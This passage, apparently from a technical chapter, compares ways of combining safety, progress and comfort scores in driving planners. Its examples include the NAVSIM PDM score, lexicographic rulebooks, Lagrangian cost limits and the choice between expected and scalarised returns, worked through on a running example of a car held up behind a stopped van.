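Every score affects the product, and a designer can weight the scores by raising them to powers. The product also solves the problem of units, because measuring progress in metres multiplies every product by 20 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on where each scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every progress score would make the products 1 for Wait, 0.77 for Edge out and 0.2 for Overtake, so the car would wait.

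### Smoothing the worst-score rule for training

Finding the largest shortfall in a list is easy, but training a network to reduce it is harder. Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that improves the combined score fastest. With a worst-score rule, the gradient comes only from the objective that is currently worst. When a different objective becomes the worst, the gradient changes abruptly.

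Murillo-González and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the rule:

combined score = −μ log Σ exp(*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)/μ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the return on objective *i*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *z*ᵢ is an ideal value slightly above 1, and μ sets the amount of smoothing. The formula becomes the Chebyshev rule as μ approaches zero and ranks policies like a weighted sum as μ grows. For the van, with equal weights, it selects Edge out when μ is below about 0.64 and Overtake when μ is above that, so too much smoothing loses the compromise that was the reason for using the rule.

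Murillo-González and colleagues add a controller to the smoothed formula, which predates their paper. The controller lowers μ as training proceeds and raises it temporarily when the gradients of different objectives conflict. They tested the method on a ground robot that had to search an area without exposing itself, on quadrotors flying among moving obstacles, and on standard simulated robots. They report that it found compromises that a weighted sum cannot reach, and that it trained more stably than nonlinear rules with fixed smoothing. Because the method improves training, a planner that only has to rank 64 finished score vectors would not benefit from it.

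### A zero cancels everything else

Wait can never win under the product rule, because its progress is zero and any candidate with all its scores above zero beats it. Suppose the oncoming lane fills up, so that Edge out's safety falls to 0.05 and Overtake's to 0.01. Edge out's product is now 0.02, Overtake's is 0.01 and Wait's is still 0, so the car edges out into dense traffic. Maximin and the Chebyshev rule with equal weights also choose Edge out, although a *w* below about 0.49 would make the Chebyshev rule choose Wait. Under the product rule, raising progress to a power doesn't help unless the power is zero.

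For other objectives, a zero should rule out the trajectory whatever its other scores. If a trajectory is certain to run somebody over, no amount of progress should make up for that. One solution is to multiply only the scores whose zeros should have this effect, and to average the rest.

### The PDM score

The driving benchmark NAVSIM does this. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, takes the metric from a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model (PDM), which ranks its own proposals in the same way:

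PDM score = no at-fault collision × drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

The benchmark holds the planned trajectory fixed for four seconds and simulates the car following it, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the five terms:

| Term | Possible scores | What lowers the score |
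|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 for a static object such as a traffic cone |
| Drivable area | 0 or 1 | Any corner of the car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas |
| Time to collision | 0 or 1 | At some moment, keeping the same speed and heading would cause a collision within 0.9 seconds |
| Progress | 0 to 1 | The car covers less of the route than the PDM planner could safely cover |
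| Comfort | 0 or 1 | Acceleration, jerk or a similar quantity exceeds a fixed limit |

The benchmark counts a collision as the car's fault if the car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision while in an intersection or across several lanes. It needs some rule for assigning fault because the other road users replay a recording, so they can't brake for the car when it drives differently than it did in the recording.

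*NAVSIM* treats collisions and leaving the road as inadmissible, so it multiplies the score by those terms. Progress and comfort, on which a driver may reasonably compromise, go into a weighted average. Time to collision is also in the average, although it concerns safety, so a near miss lowers the average by 5/12, as much as making no progress. The weights, which are 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for comfort, come from the PDM planner and an earlier competition. *NAVSIM* notes that equal weights would have left the top three of its 2024 challenge in the same order.

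Some papers include a third multiplied term in the scoring formula, for driving direction. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes it in the formula but leaves it out of training and results because of an implementation problem. An update to the benchmark records the term but does not count it in the score. So in the first version of NAVSIM, driving on the wrong side of the road does not in itself lower the score.

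The terms are multiplied within each scene before any averaging across scenes, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains, so the final score can't be calculated from the averages of the separate terms. For example, if a planner collides in 10% of scenes and leaves the road in 10%, the multiplied part averages 0.9 if both failures occur in the same scenes and 0.8 if they never occur together.

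Putting progress in the average removes the product's defect, so a car that stands still with everything else perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58, instead of zero. The older nuPlan benchmark, whose metric the PDM score closely follows, also multiplies by a term that is zero if the car makes less than 20% of the recorded driver's progress. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, dropped that term from the PDM planner because a planner choosing its next move can't know how far a human would have gone.

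Standing still doesn't always lower the progress score, either. NAVSIM discards low progress scores when the PDM planner could safely have covered less than five metres, so a car waiting in a queue isn't penalised. That planner searches only paths along the lane centre or a metre to either side, so it would probably find no way round the van. In that case, Wait would lose no points for progress if the car was already close behind the van. The figure of 0.58 applies to a car that stops with open road ahead.

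### What NAVSIM v2 changes

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark's second version. Its extended score keeps the original two multiplied terms and adds two more, for driving direction and obeying traffic lights. The average keeps time to collision and progress, weighted 5 each, and replaces comfort with three terms weighted 2 each, so the divisor is now 16.

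*CodeWAM* (2026) gives the thresholds. Lane keeping fails if the car strays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside an intersection. One comfort term now includes the recorded motion just before the plan begins, so a jolt at the start counts. The other compares plans made at successive moments. Driving direction scores 1 if the car covers less than two metres in oncoming lanes within a second, 0.5 if it covers at least two but less than six, and 0 if it covers six or more. Six metres in a second is about 22 km/h, so a car passing the van at that speed would score zero even with no oncoming traffic.

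Cao and colleagues added a filter for cases like this. If the recorded human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, the benchmark drops the penalty. They give the example of a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Overtake's direction score then depends on what one person did, and is 1 if the recorded driver overtook and 0 if the driver waited. Cao and colleagues concede that the filter may hide real failures, since human driving isn't always a safe standard.

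The filter also affects rankings. A bug had stopped it from removing some human errors, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists scores from before and after the fix. The paper's planner, DrivoR, rose from 45.3 to 48.3 out of 100, putting it ahead of a rival, ZTRS, which rose from 45.5 to 48.1.

The second version also tests each planner in two stages. After the first four seconds, the planner receives synthetic camera images from positions around the recorded driver's endpoint. The benchmark scores the planner's new plans, gives most weight to those that start closest to where the planner's car ended up in the first stage, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. Multiplying the stages matched full simulation better than averaging them. Cao and colleagues think this is probably because most of the terms are either 0 or 1. Over 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation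 of 0.89 with scores from nuPlan's simulator, compared with 0.83 for the one-stage score. That comparison left out three terms that the simulator doesn't support. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

On the March 2026 leaderboard, the multiplied terms have the largest effect on final scores. In the first stage, the planner LTFv6 had a progress score of 84.4 but stayed on the drivable area in only 86.6% of scenes, and its final score was 31.9. SimScale had a lower progress score, 69.6, but stayed on the drivable area in 99.1% of scenes, and its final score was 53.2. The extended scores near 90 that many papers report aren't comparable with these, because they come from a single stage on the older test scenes.

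### When the veto acts on predictions

The benchmark computes its terms afterwards from the recorded positions of everyone on the road, but a planner choosing between candidates has only a network's predictions of those terms. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the predictions using the benchmark's own formula, as CLOVER does. Applying the formula to predictions changes what the veto does.

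Suppose the original PDM score is used to compare two candidates on an open road. One stands still and scores 0.58. It makes no progress, but its other terms can stay perfect because NAVSIM doesn't count collisions against a stationary car. Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, which adapts the extended score for an open-source driving system, also skips the time-to-collision check while the car is stopped. The other candidate makes full progress and has perfect predictions except for a no-collision score of 0.9, so it scores 0.9 and wins. If it then hits another car, its benchmark score is zero. The collision term works as a veto when it is computed from true labels, but here the predicted term only lowered the score by 10%.

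The moving candidate scores higher than standing still until its predicted no-collision score falls to 7/12. A network trained on pass/fail labels outputs roughly the probability of a pass. If the score is read that way, the planner would accept a collision risk of up to 5/12, or 42%, rather than stand still. Under the extended score, standing still scores 11/16, or 0.69, which lowers the limit to 31%. These limits are calculated from the formulas, and nobody has measured them in a planner.

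They are also too high for most real trajectories, because a trajectory that may well hit something will usually have a poor time-to-collision score too. If the two predictions are equal, the 42% falls to about 32%. If the planner is sure that the time-to-collision test will fail, the moving candidate can't win at all, because it loses as many points there as it gains from progress. Even so, 32% is an absurdly high risk of hitting somebody to accept just to avoid standing still.

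If the aim is a high average PDM score, the planner is right to prefer a 90% chance of 1 to a certain 0.58. But a crash scores only 0.58 less than standing still, and no real driver would treat the difference as so small.

Li and colleagues found that 8.4% of the trajectories proposed by the planner MeanFuser and 16.6% of those proposed by the planner DiffusionDrive failed the collision test on the benchmark's training scenes. Of two trajectories a few centimetres apart, one can pass and the other fail, so a scorer will often be unsure about trajectories near the boundary.

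A designer can strengthen the veto by raising the predicted term to a power. For NAVSIM v2, *Driving on Registers* uses powers of 10 for collisions, 13 for the drivable area and 6 for direction, and weights of 14 for time to collision, 15 for progress and 2 for comfort. Standing still now scores 16/31, or 0.52. A no-collision prediction of 0.9 shrinks to 0.35, so the moving candidate loses, and it can now win only if its predicted collision risk is below about 6%. In the paper's illustrated example, the planner with these settings chose much shorter and less aggressive trajectories. But the researchers picked the powers to do well on the benchmark, so the 6% limit is a by-product rather than a judgment about acceptable risk.

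*Hydra-MDP*, by contrast, adds up weighted logarithms of the predicted terms, which gives the same ranking as raising each term to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The power is typically between 0.1 and 1 for the collision term, and between 1 and 10 for the averaged part. At these powers, the veto is never stronger than in the metric and can be far weaker. For example, a power of 0.1 turns a prediction of 0.9 into 0.99. The planner still won the 2024 challenge. Its designers searched for weights that would compensate for how imperfectly the network had learned each term, so a low weight on collisions doesn't mean they thought collisions were unimportant.

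### Graded vetoes in Mosaic

*Mosaic* deliberately uses a graded collision penalty instead of a strict veto. Its collision score is 1 minus the largest share of the car's outline that overlaps another object, so an overlap of a tenth scores 0.9, and a light scrape scores nearly 1 and barely lowers the total. The drivable-area score is the share of positions inside the area. *Mosaic* multiplies these two scores by a direction score and by a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2).

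*Mosaic* also brings back a penalty for standing still. It divides the planned distance by the distance expected at the car's current speed. If the ratio is below 0.2, the score is multiplied by a further factor that falls in proportion to the ratio, down to zero for a plan that goes nowhere. A plan that covers a tenth of the expected distance loses half its score. This resembles nuPlan's 20% rule, but it doesn't require knowing what a human would have done. It also brings back the product's defect, because a plan to stop on the spot would score almost nothing when the car is rolling up behind the van.

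The car can still stop, because a separate check runs before any scoring and rejects every plan that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. If no plan passes, the car brakes at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as the emergency stop in the two planners that *Mosaic* combines. Over 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, each of those planners alone had 25 at-fault collisions and *Mosaic* had 16, a reduction that the paper credits to the check. The check also relies on a prediction that other road users will keep their present velocity, but it rejects plans before they are scored, so good progress can't make up for a predicted collision.

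## Priorities, thresholds and limits

The check that *Mosaic* runs before scoring is a limit, because it rules out any plan that fails, however much progress the plan makes. A designer can base a whole combination rule on this idea, either by ranking the objectives or by setting a minimum for some of them. Either way, nobody has to decide how much safety a unit of progress is worth.

Under *strict priority*, or lexicographic order, a planner compares candidates on the most important objective and moves to the next only if they tie exactly, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The car behind the van chooses Wait if safety comes first and Overtake if progress does. It never chooses Edge out, which isn't the best on either objective.

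*Thresholded priority* treats all scores at or above a threshold as equal. With a safety threshold of 0.5, Edge out and Wait tie on safety, and Edge out wins because it scores higher on progress. *Maximisation under a limit* discards every candidate with a safety score below 0.5 and takes the one with the most progress, which is again Edge out. The two rules differ only when every candidate scores below 0.5 on safety, in which case thresholded priority takes the safest one and a plain limit leaves nothing to choose.

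The planner selects Edge out for any threshold above 0.1 and up to 0.55, Overtake for lower thresholds, and Wait for higher ones. With two objectives, a limit can select any candidate on the Pareto front. If the limit is set at that candidate's own score, no other candidate that meets it can make more progress, because it would then dominate the first.

The choice changes abruptly when the threshold passes 0.55, Edge out's safety score. If the designer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56, the car goes back to waiting and loses 0.4 of progress because Edge out's safety is 0.01 too low. A small prediction error can also change the choice. At a threshold of 0.56, the car edges out if the scorer rates that action's safety 0.01 too high. A weighted sum can also switch actions after a small change, but only between candidates with nearly equal combined scores, so choosing the wrong one barely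 lowers the combined score.

### Why strict priority needs a tolerance

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with costs, where lower is better. Under strict priority, costs of (3.005, 100) beat costs of (3.006, 2) because the first cost is 0.001 lower, even though the second is 98 higher.

Predicted scores have many decimal places and rarely tie, so lower-priority objectives almost never affect the choice. The deciding difference may also be smaller than the scorer's error, in which case the choice depends on noise. These problems are smaller with pass/fail labels. Most good trajectories would tie on the true collision label, so progress would decide between them, but a network might predict 0.993 for one and 0.991 for another.

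The usual fix is to treat nearly equal scores as ties. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a fixed threshold from a *slack*, which accepts every action that scores within a set distance of the best available action. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds this kind of slack to Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the values of actions.

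A slack always leaves at least one candidate, but the cut-off it sets depends on which other candidates are available. In the van example, a slack of 0.5 on safety gives a cut-off of 0.5, and Edge out wins. If the car can't wait, perhaps because it has stopped on a level crossing, the best remaining safety score is Edge out's 0.55. The cut-off then drops to 0.05, so Overtake qualifies and wins. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would still select Edge out.

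Halder and colleagues use a third method, which sorts the violations of each rule into intervals. They note that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. In their running example, a car is behind a broken-down vehicle, and its planner ranks collision avoidance first, progress second and staying in lane third. Several trajectories pass the vehicle safely and get about equally far. With strict priority, the planner picks the one that gets slightly further than the rest, even though it never returns to its lane. When the small differences in progress fall into one interval, the planner uses the lane rule to break the tie and picks a trajectory that passes the vehicle and then moves back. Two nearly equal violations still count as different if they fall on opposite sides of an interval's edge.

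With a limited number of levels, the whole ranking fits into one number. In this example collision has two levels (0 or 1), progress has seven (0 to 6) and lane keeping has four (0 to 3), and the combined cost is

cost = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping

The lane term is at most 3, so it cannot outweigh one level of progress, and the two lower terms together cannot outweigh a collision. The best trajectory scores 5, the one that never returns to its lane scores 7, and one that hits something scores 48. Strict priority over a finite set of levels is therefore a weighted sum with very unequal weights. On a continuous scale, a single number generally cannot represent strict priority, which violates the continuity axiom of decision theory.

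Halder and colleagues tested this with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. A planner that optimised one rule at a time found no solution in 51.3% of them, because it had to discard every sampled trajectory that failed to preserve the best result on the higher-priority rules. Where it found a solution, the quality was nearly the same as with the single number, but it took 4.9 seconds on average instead of 0.38. Both times are longer than the 0.2 seconds between the simulated car's replanning steps.

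### Rulebooks for driving

A real car has far more than three objectives to rank. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy ranked them for its self-driving cars. Each *rule* gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies. A *rulebook* orders a set of rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates a higher-priority rule less.

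Censi and colleagues treat no outcome as forbidden, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car must take the least terrible one. They therefore recommend violation scores that measure how badly a rule is broken. The score for a speed rule can be how long the car exceeds the limit. The score for a collision rule can be the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash at least slows down.

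One of their experiments resembles the van example without the oncoming traffic. Getting past a stationary vehicle ranks highest, so waiting behind it is the worst option. The car crosses the lane boundary if leaving enough room ranks above staying in lane, but stays in its lane and passes close by if the order is reversed.

In another experiment the car can't avoid a crash, because a vehicle has appeared in each lane about 12 metres ahead. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits a vehicle that is driving the wrong way. The second ranking leads to a faster impact, but one for which the car isn't to blame. A software team shouldn't be left to make that choice, and Censi and colleagues agree that public regulation should settle the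 priorities that concern safety and liability. Their production rulebook had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

Rankings also differ in practice. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret the second manoeuvre as putting comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Their benchmark defines 19 driving objectives and a rulebook that users can adapt to different contexts. The definition of a rule can matter as much as its rank. If a clearance rule records only the closest approach, a car can pass slightly too close to many vehicles and receive only a small penalty. Adding up the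 violations makes the penalty grow with each one.

A rulebook of this kind compares outcomes that have already happened, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk, which may be an average, a worst case or a tail-risk measure, and a threshold. Only risk above the threshold counts as a violation:

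violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Thresholds prevent the planner from pursuing tiny reductions in a risk that is already acceptable. But all trajectories that meet every threshold tie, so a designer who wants the planner to choose the fastest of them has to set the threshold for progress higher than any trajectory can reach.

In Wongpiromsarn's illustration, a car approaches pedestrians on the pavement at 15 m/s. If it keeps its speed, it has a 0.1% chance of hitting someone who steps out. Slowing gently raises the chance to 1%, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. Braking to a stop or moving a metre sideways avoids any collision. If the acceptable collision probability is 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, since this breaks no other rule. If the threshold is stricter, the car moves sideways when the lane rule allows a metre's deviation and brakes to a stop otherwise. Wongpiromsarn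 concludes that no trajectory is best under every reasonable threshold.

Finding the best policy under such a rulebook is a separate problem when there is a continuous range of policies instead of a short list. The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies the rules in order. At each rule, it keeps the remaining policies that meet the threshold or, if none does, those that come closest. It can stop at any time and bound how far its answer is from the best possible one at each level, provided the designer knows how quickly each risk can change with the policy.

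In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) give up exact priority to save time. Their controller groups nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency). It adds a squared penalty for breaking the rules in each tier, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude between tiers. A large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a small safety violation, and squaring makes the penalty for the smallest violations close to zero.

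The controller replans ten times a second, and each plan took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104. In 150 recorded Waymo scenarios, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers', but it was 2.3 points lower than theirs on the speed limit and 2.1 points lower on staying on the drivable surface. The controller records how far it relaxes each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can see these trade-offs.

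### Limits on a total cost

In reinforcement learning, a limit usually applies to a total over many decisions. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step produces a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays within a budget *d*:

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ *d*

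Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor for costs can differ from the one for rewards.

The most common way to train a policy under such a limit is to turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The agent maximises

expected return − λ × (expected cost − *d*)

After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the expected cost is above the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is under the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one network estimates future reward and another estimates future cost.

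So the designer chooses the budget, and the algorithm finds the weight. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models inside a learned simulator, contrasts this with subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, which makes the result sensitive to a hand-picked weight. It normalises rewards and costs separately, much as GDPO does, and updates the multiplier from the violations in each batch.

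### What happens when the limit is on an average

Suppose the planner behind the van must keep its average safety score at 0.5 or higher. The penalised score is then

progress + λ × (safety − 0.5)

At λ = 0, the planner overtakes. Overtake's safety score of 0.1 is 0.4 below the limit, so λ rises by an amount proportional to 0.4. It keeps rising until it passes 1.11, where Wait has the higher combined score. Wait's safety score is 0.5 above the limit, so λ falls by an amount proportional to 0.5 and the planner overtakes again. In the long run, λ stays around 1.11, and the planner overtakes five times for every four times it waits.

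This mixture is 56% Overtake and 44% Wait, with an average safety score of exactly 0.5 and average progress of 0.56. No other mixture makes more progress within the limit. This one makes more progress than Edge out, which scores 0.4, by taking the most dangerous action more than half the time.

The planner never selects Edge out. At λ = 1.11 its penalised score is 0.46, while Wait and Overtake both score 0.56. For any fixed λ the penalised score is a weighted sum, so it can select only candidates on the convex hull. This value of λ corresponds to the weight of 0.474 at which a weighted sum switches from Wait to Overtake.

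A training run may not produce the mixture. If it stops while λ is slightly below 1.11, the finished policy overtakes every time. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) mentions a variant that adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback method, to reduce this swinging around the limit.

A stronger penalty can make the planner choose the compromise again. The research platform *stable-worldmodel* (2026) includes a solver that applies multipliers to a single sequence of actions instead of a long-run average. It also adds a penalty of ρ times the square of any violation, and increases ρ as it runs. For the van, with λ at zero, Edge out has the best penalised score once ρ exceeds 3.75. Above that value, the squared term penalises Overtake by more than 0.6 but doesn't affect Edge out, which is within the limit.

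### Averages, trips and single decisions

The same number can be a limit on very different things. Hayes and colleagues make the distinction with a commuter, who may want to balance time, cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. For the van, a minimum safety score of 0.5 leads to three different plans:

| What must average at least 0.5 | Best plan | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
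| All encounters with vans | Overtake 56% of the time, otherwise wait | 0.56 |
| Each trip, with two vans per trip | Overtake one van and wait behind the other | 0.5 |
| Each decision | Edge out every time | 0.4 |

A limit on the average, like a random choice between Wait and Overtake, suits quantities that add up, such as fuel use, better than it suits crash risk. A limit on each trip is stricter, but it still lets the planner drive recklessly at the end of a trip if it drove carefully at the start. The planner must also remember how much of the limit it has used, which is the problem with running totals that Roijers and colleagues raised.

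Setting a limit for each decision prevents such trade-offs, but small permitted risks can still add up. Latyshev and colleagues calculate that a limit of one violation per three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

### A world-model planner with a cost limit

Latyshev and colleagues built SPOWL, a planner for simulated robots that have to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. It uses a *world model*, a learned network that predicts what will happen after an action. For each imagined sequence of three actions, SPOWL combines the model's predicted rewards and costs with learned estimates of the rewards and costs that come later. SPOWL also trains an ordinary policy, with a multiplier and a very tight cost limit, to use as a cautious fallback.

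An earlier method, constrained cross-entropy planning, keeps only the imagined sequences whose predicted cost is below a fixed limit. Latyshev and colleagues found no good value for that limit. When it was low, the robot hardly explored and learned little, and when it was higher, violations rose steeply. The predicted costs also change during training. Early on, the policy is unsafe and the model predicts high costs for nearly every sequence, so almost none qualify.

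SPOWL therefore takes its limits from the policy. It simulates several action sequences from the policy, averages their predicted reward and cost, and keeps the candidate sequences that match or beat both averages. If none qualifies, it uses the policy's own sequences. Before acting, it compares the plan's first action with the policy's action and takes the planned one only if its predicted value is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher. This last test is close to dominance, so it needs neither a weight nor a fixed threshold.

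The table gives the reward and cost per episode on four of the seven tasks, after 5 million steps of training. TD-MPC2, the planner that SPOWL builds on, does not account for safety. SafeDreamer is another world-model planner with a cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian uses a multiplier but no world model, and its cost limit here is 2 per episode.

| Task (reward / cost) | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian |
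|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 |
| Point robot, harder course | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 |
| Car | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 |
| Four-legged "Doggo" | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

SPOWL earned less reward than TD-MPC2 on every task but avoided most of the safety cost. SafeDreamer had lower costs than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks, though often because its robot achieved very little. On a task with a four-legged "Ant" robot, SafeDreamer couldn't collect training data because it needs longer episodes than the task sometimes provides, so that task is little use for comparing the two methods.

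Using a multiplier to include a limit in the training objective does not guarantee that the finished policy will stay within it. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded its limit of 2 on five of the seven tasks, and on the other two it stayed within the limit but earned almost no reward. More training might have helped, as methods without a world model usually need more of it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that multiplier methods may meet a budget only on average if the network that estimates cost is inaccurate. SPOWL can also break limits early in training, which Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for use on real robots.

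### The hidden exchange rate

Limits are attractive because people often know what level of an objective is acceptable but not how much of it they would trade for another. Someone other than the designer sets a speed limit or an emissions budget, and a regulator can check that the planner meets it without examining the planner's weights. With a limit on crash risk, the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress would justify a slightly higher risk.

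A limit still implies a strange answer to that question. With a safety threshold of 0.5, no amount of progress makes up for a safety score below 0.5, and extra safety above it only breaks ties. If the planner had a fifth candidate with 0.41 for progress and 0.5 for safety, it would choose it over Edge out. That would give up 0.05 of safety for 0.01 of progress, which few people who set 0.5 as a minimum would have intended.

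When a multiplier enforces the limit, its final value shows the exchange rate. In the averaging example, λ = 1.11 means that lowering the required average safety by 0.01 would gain about 0.011 of progress. A designer who finds that rate absurd has a reason to move the limit, but adjusting the limit for that reason still means choosing an exchange rate.

### When no candidate meets the limit

Suppose a lorry comes up fast behind the waiting car, and the safety scores of Wait, Edge out and Overtake become 0.45, 0.4 and 0.1. None reaches the threshold of 0.5, so the planner cannot choose an action if its only rule is to maximise progress among the safe candidates. The designer needs a second rule for such situations, which are the ones where the choice matters most.

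Thresholded priority and Wongpiromsarn's algorithm both choose the option closest to the threshold, which here is Wait. SPOWL returns to its cautious policy, while *CoPlanner* and *Mosaic* brake hard. Hard braking may be wrong when a lorry is close behind, and a fixed fallback can't adjust for that. Halder and colleagues propose requiring a human operator or an automated checker to approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule, and keeping a collision-avoiding manoeuvre ready in case approval doesn't come.

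*Towards Safe World Models* recommends that evaluations report what a planner does when no plan satisfies its limit. Otherwise, a planner that often stops because it finds no acceptable plan could appear to have become better at predicting risk.

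## Uncertain outcomes: averaging before or after combining

The rules so far mostly assume that a candidate's scores are known. But when a car edges out past a van, the result depends on whether an oncoming driver slows down, which the planner doesn't know. The planner can average each score over the possible outcomes and then combine the averages, or it can combine the scores for each outcome and then average the results. The order doesn't matter for a weighted sum, but it often changes the result for products, worst-score rules and other nonlinear rules.

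### The two criteria

For a policy, the outcomes are returns. If **R** is the vector of returns from one episode, *u* is the utility function and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, the two criteria are:

scalarised expected return (SER) = *u*(E[**R**])

expected scalarised return (ESR) = E[*u*(**R**)]

SER averages the returns before applying the utility function, and ESR applies it to each episode's return before averaging. Suppose half of a policy's episodes return (4, 0), the other half return (0, 4), and the utility of a return is its smaller entry. The average return is (2, 2), so the policy scores 2 under SER. But every episode has a utility of 0, so it scores 0 under ESR. A policy that always returns (1, 1) scores 1 under both criteria, so it is worse than the first policy under SER but better under ESR.

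A weighted sum with both weights set to 0.5 gives 2 for (4, 0), (0, 4) and their average, (2, 2), so ESR and SER agree. They agree for any other weights too, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that ESR can never exceed SER for concave utilities, which have diminishing returns. ESR can exceed SER if the utility favours extremes. For example, if the utility were the larger entry, ESR would be 4 and SER would be 2.

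The order also affects whether a nonlinear rule selects Edge out. Suppose the planner multiplies progress by safety and may choose at random between waiting and overtaking. If it overtakes 56% of the time, it averages 0.56 on progress and 0.5 on safety. The product is 0.28, which is higher than Edge out's 0.22. A limit on average safety led to the same mixture. If the planner instead multiplies the scores within each encounter before averaging, waiting scores 0 and overtaking scores 0.1. The mixture then averages less than 0.06, so the planner selects Edge out.

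### A fleet's record and a passenger's trip

SER suits quantities that add up over a fleet's many trips, such as energy use and delay. ESR suits a single passenger's trip, and also harms such as crashes, which good results on other trips can't offset. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, arriving early on some days makes up for arriving late on others, so SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, arriving early on other days doesn't help, so ESR is appropriate.

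Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, trained policies under both criteria for a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the ESR policy served both groups every time, while the SER policy served only one group per episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second, so it was fair only on average. In one illustrated episode, the taxi had served the first group three times by step 25. The ESR policy then switched to the second group, while the SER policy continued with the first. In a maze task with three objectives, the SER policy earned higher average returns, but its returns varied much more between episodes.

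Sometimes ESR and SER both matter, as does the harm done at each moment. Mertens and colleagues simulated a company that assigns three workers of different skill to three toxic tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's utility falls steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. The policy trained for ESR rotated the workers so that each one's monthly dose stayed near 400, though daily doses sometimes exceeded the limit. The policy trained for SER protected the two more skilled workers and gave the least skilled one far more exposure.

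A policy that accounted only for daily doses tended to keep each worker on the task that matched their skill. By the simulation's formula, the most skilled worker would then get about 17.5 units a day, which is within the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. Mertens and colleagues also tried multiplying the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together, and the resulting policy exposed the least skilled worker even more than the SER policy did. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need that optimising for ESR alone would not have revealed. The experiment is only an illustration, with three runs per method and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

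### What a vector of averages leaves out

Many driving scorers average before combining by default, because a predicted probability of passing a test is already an average over possible outcomes. A planner that multiplies these predictions therefore combines averages, while the NAVSIM benchmark combines actual results.

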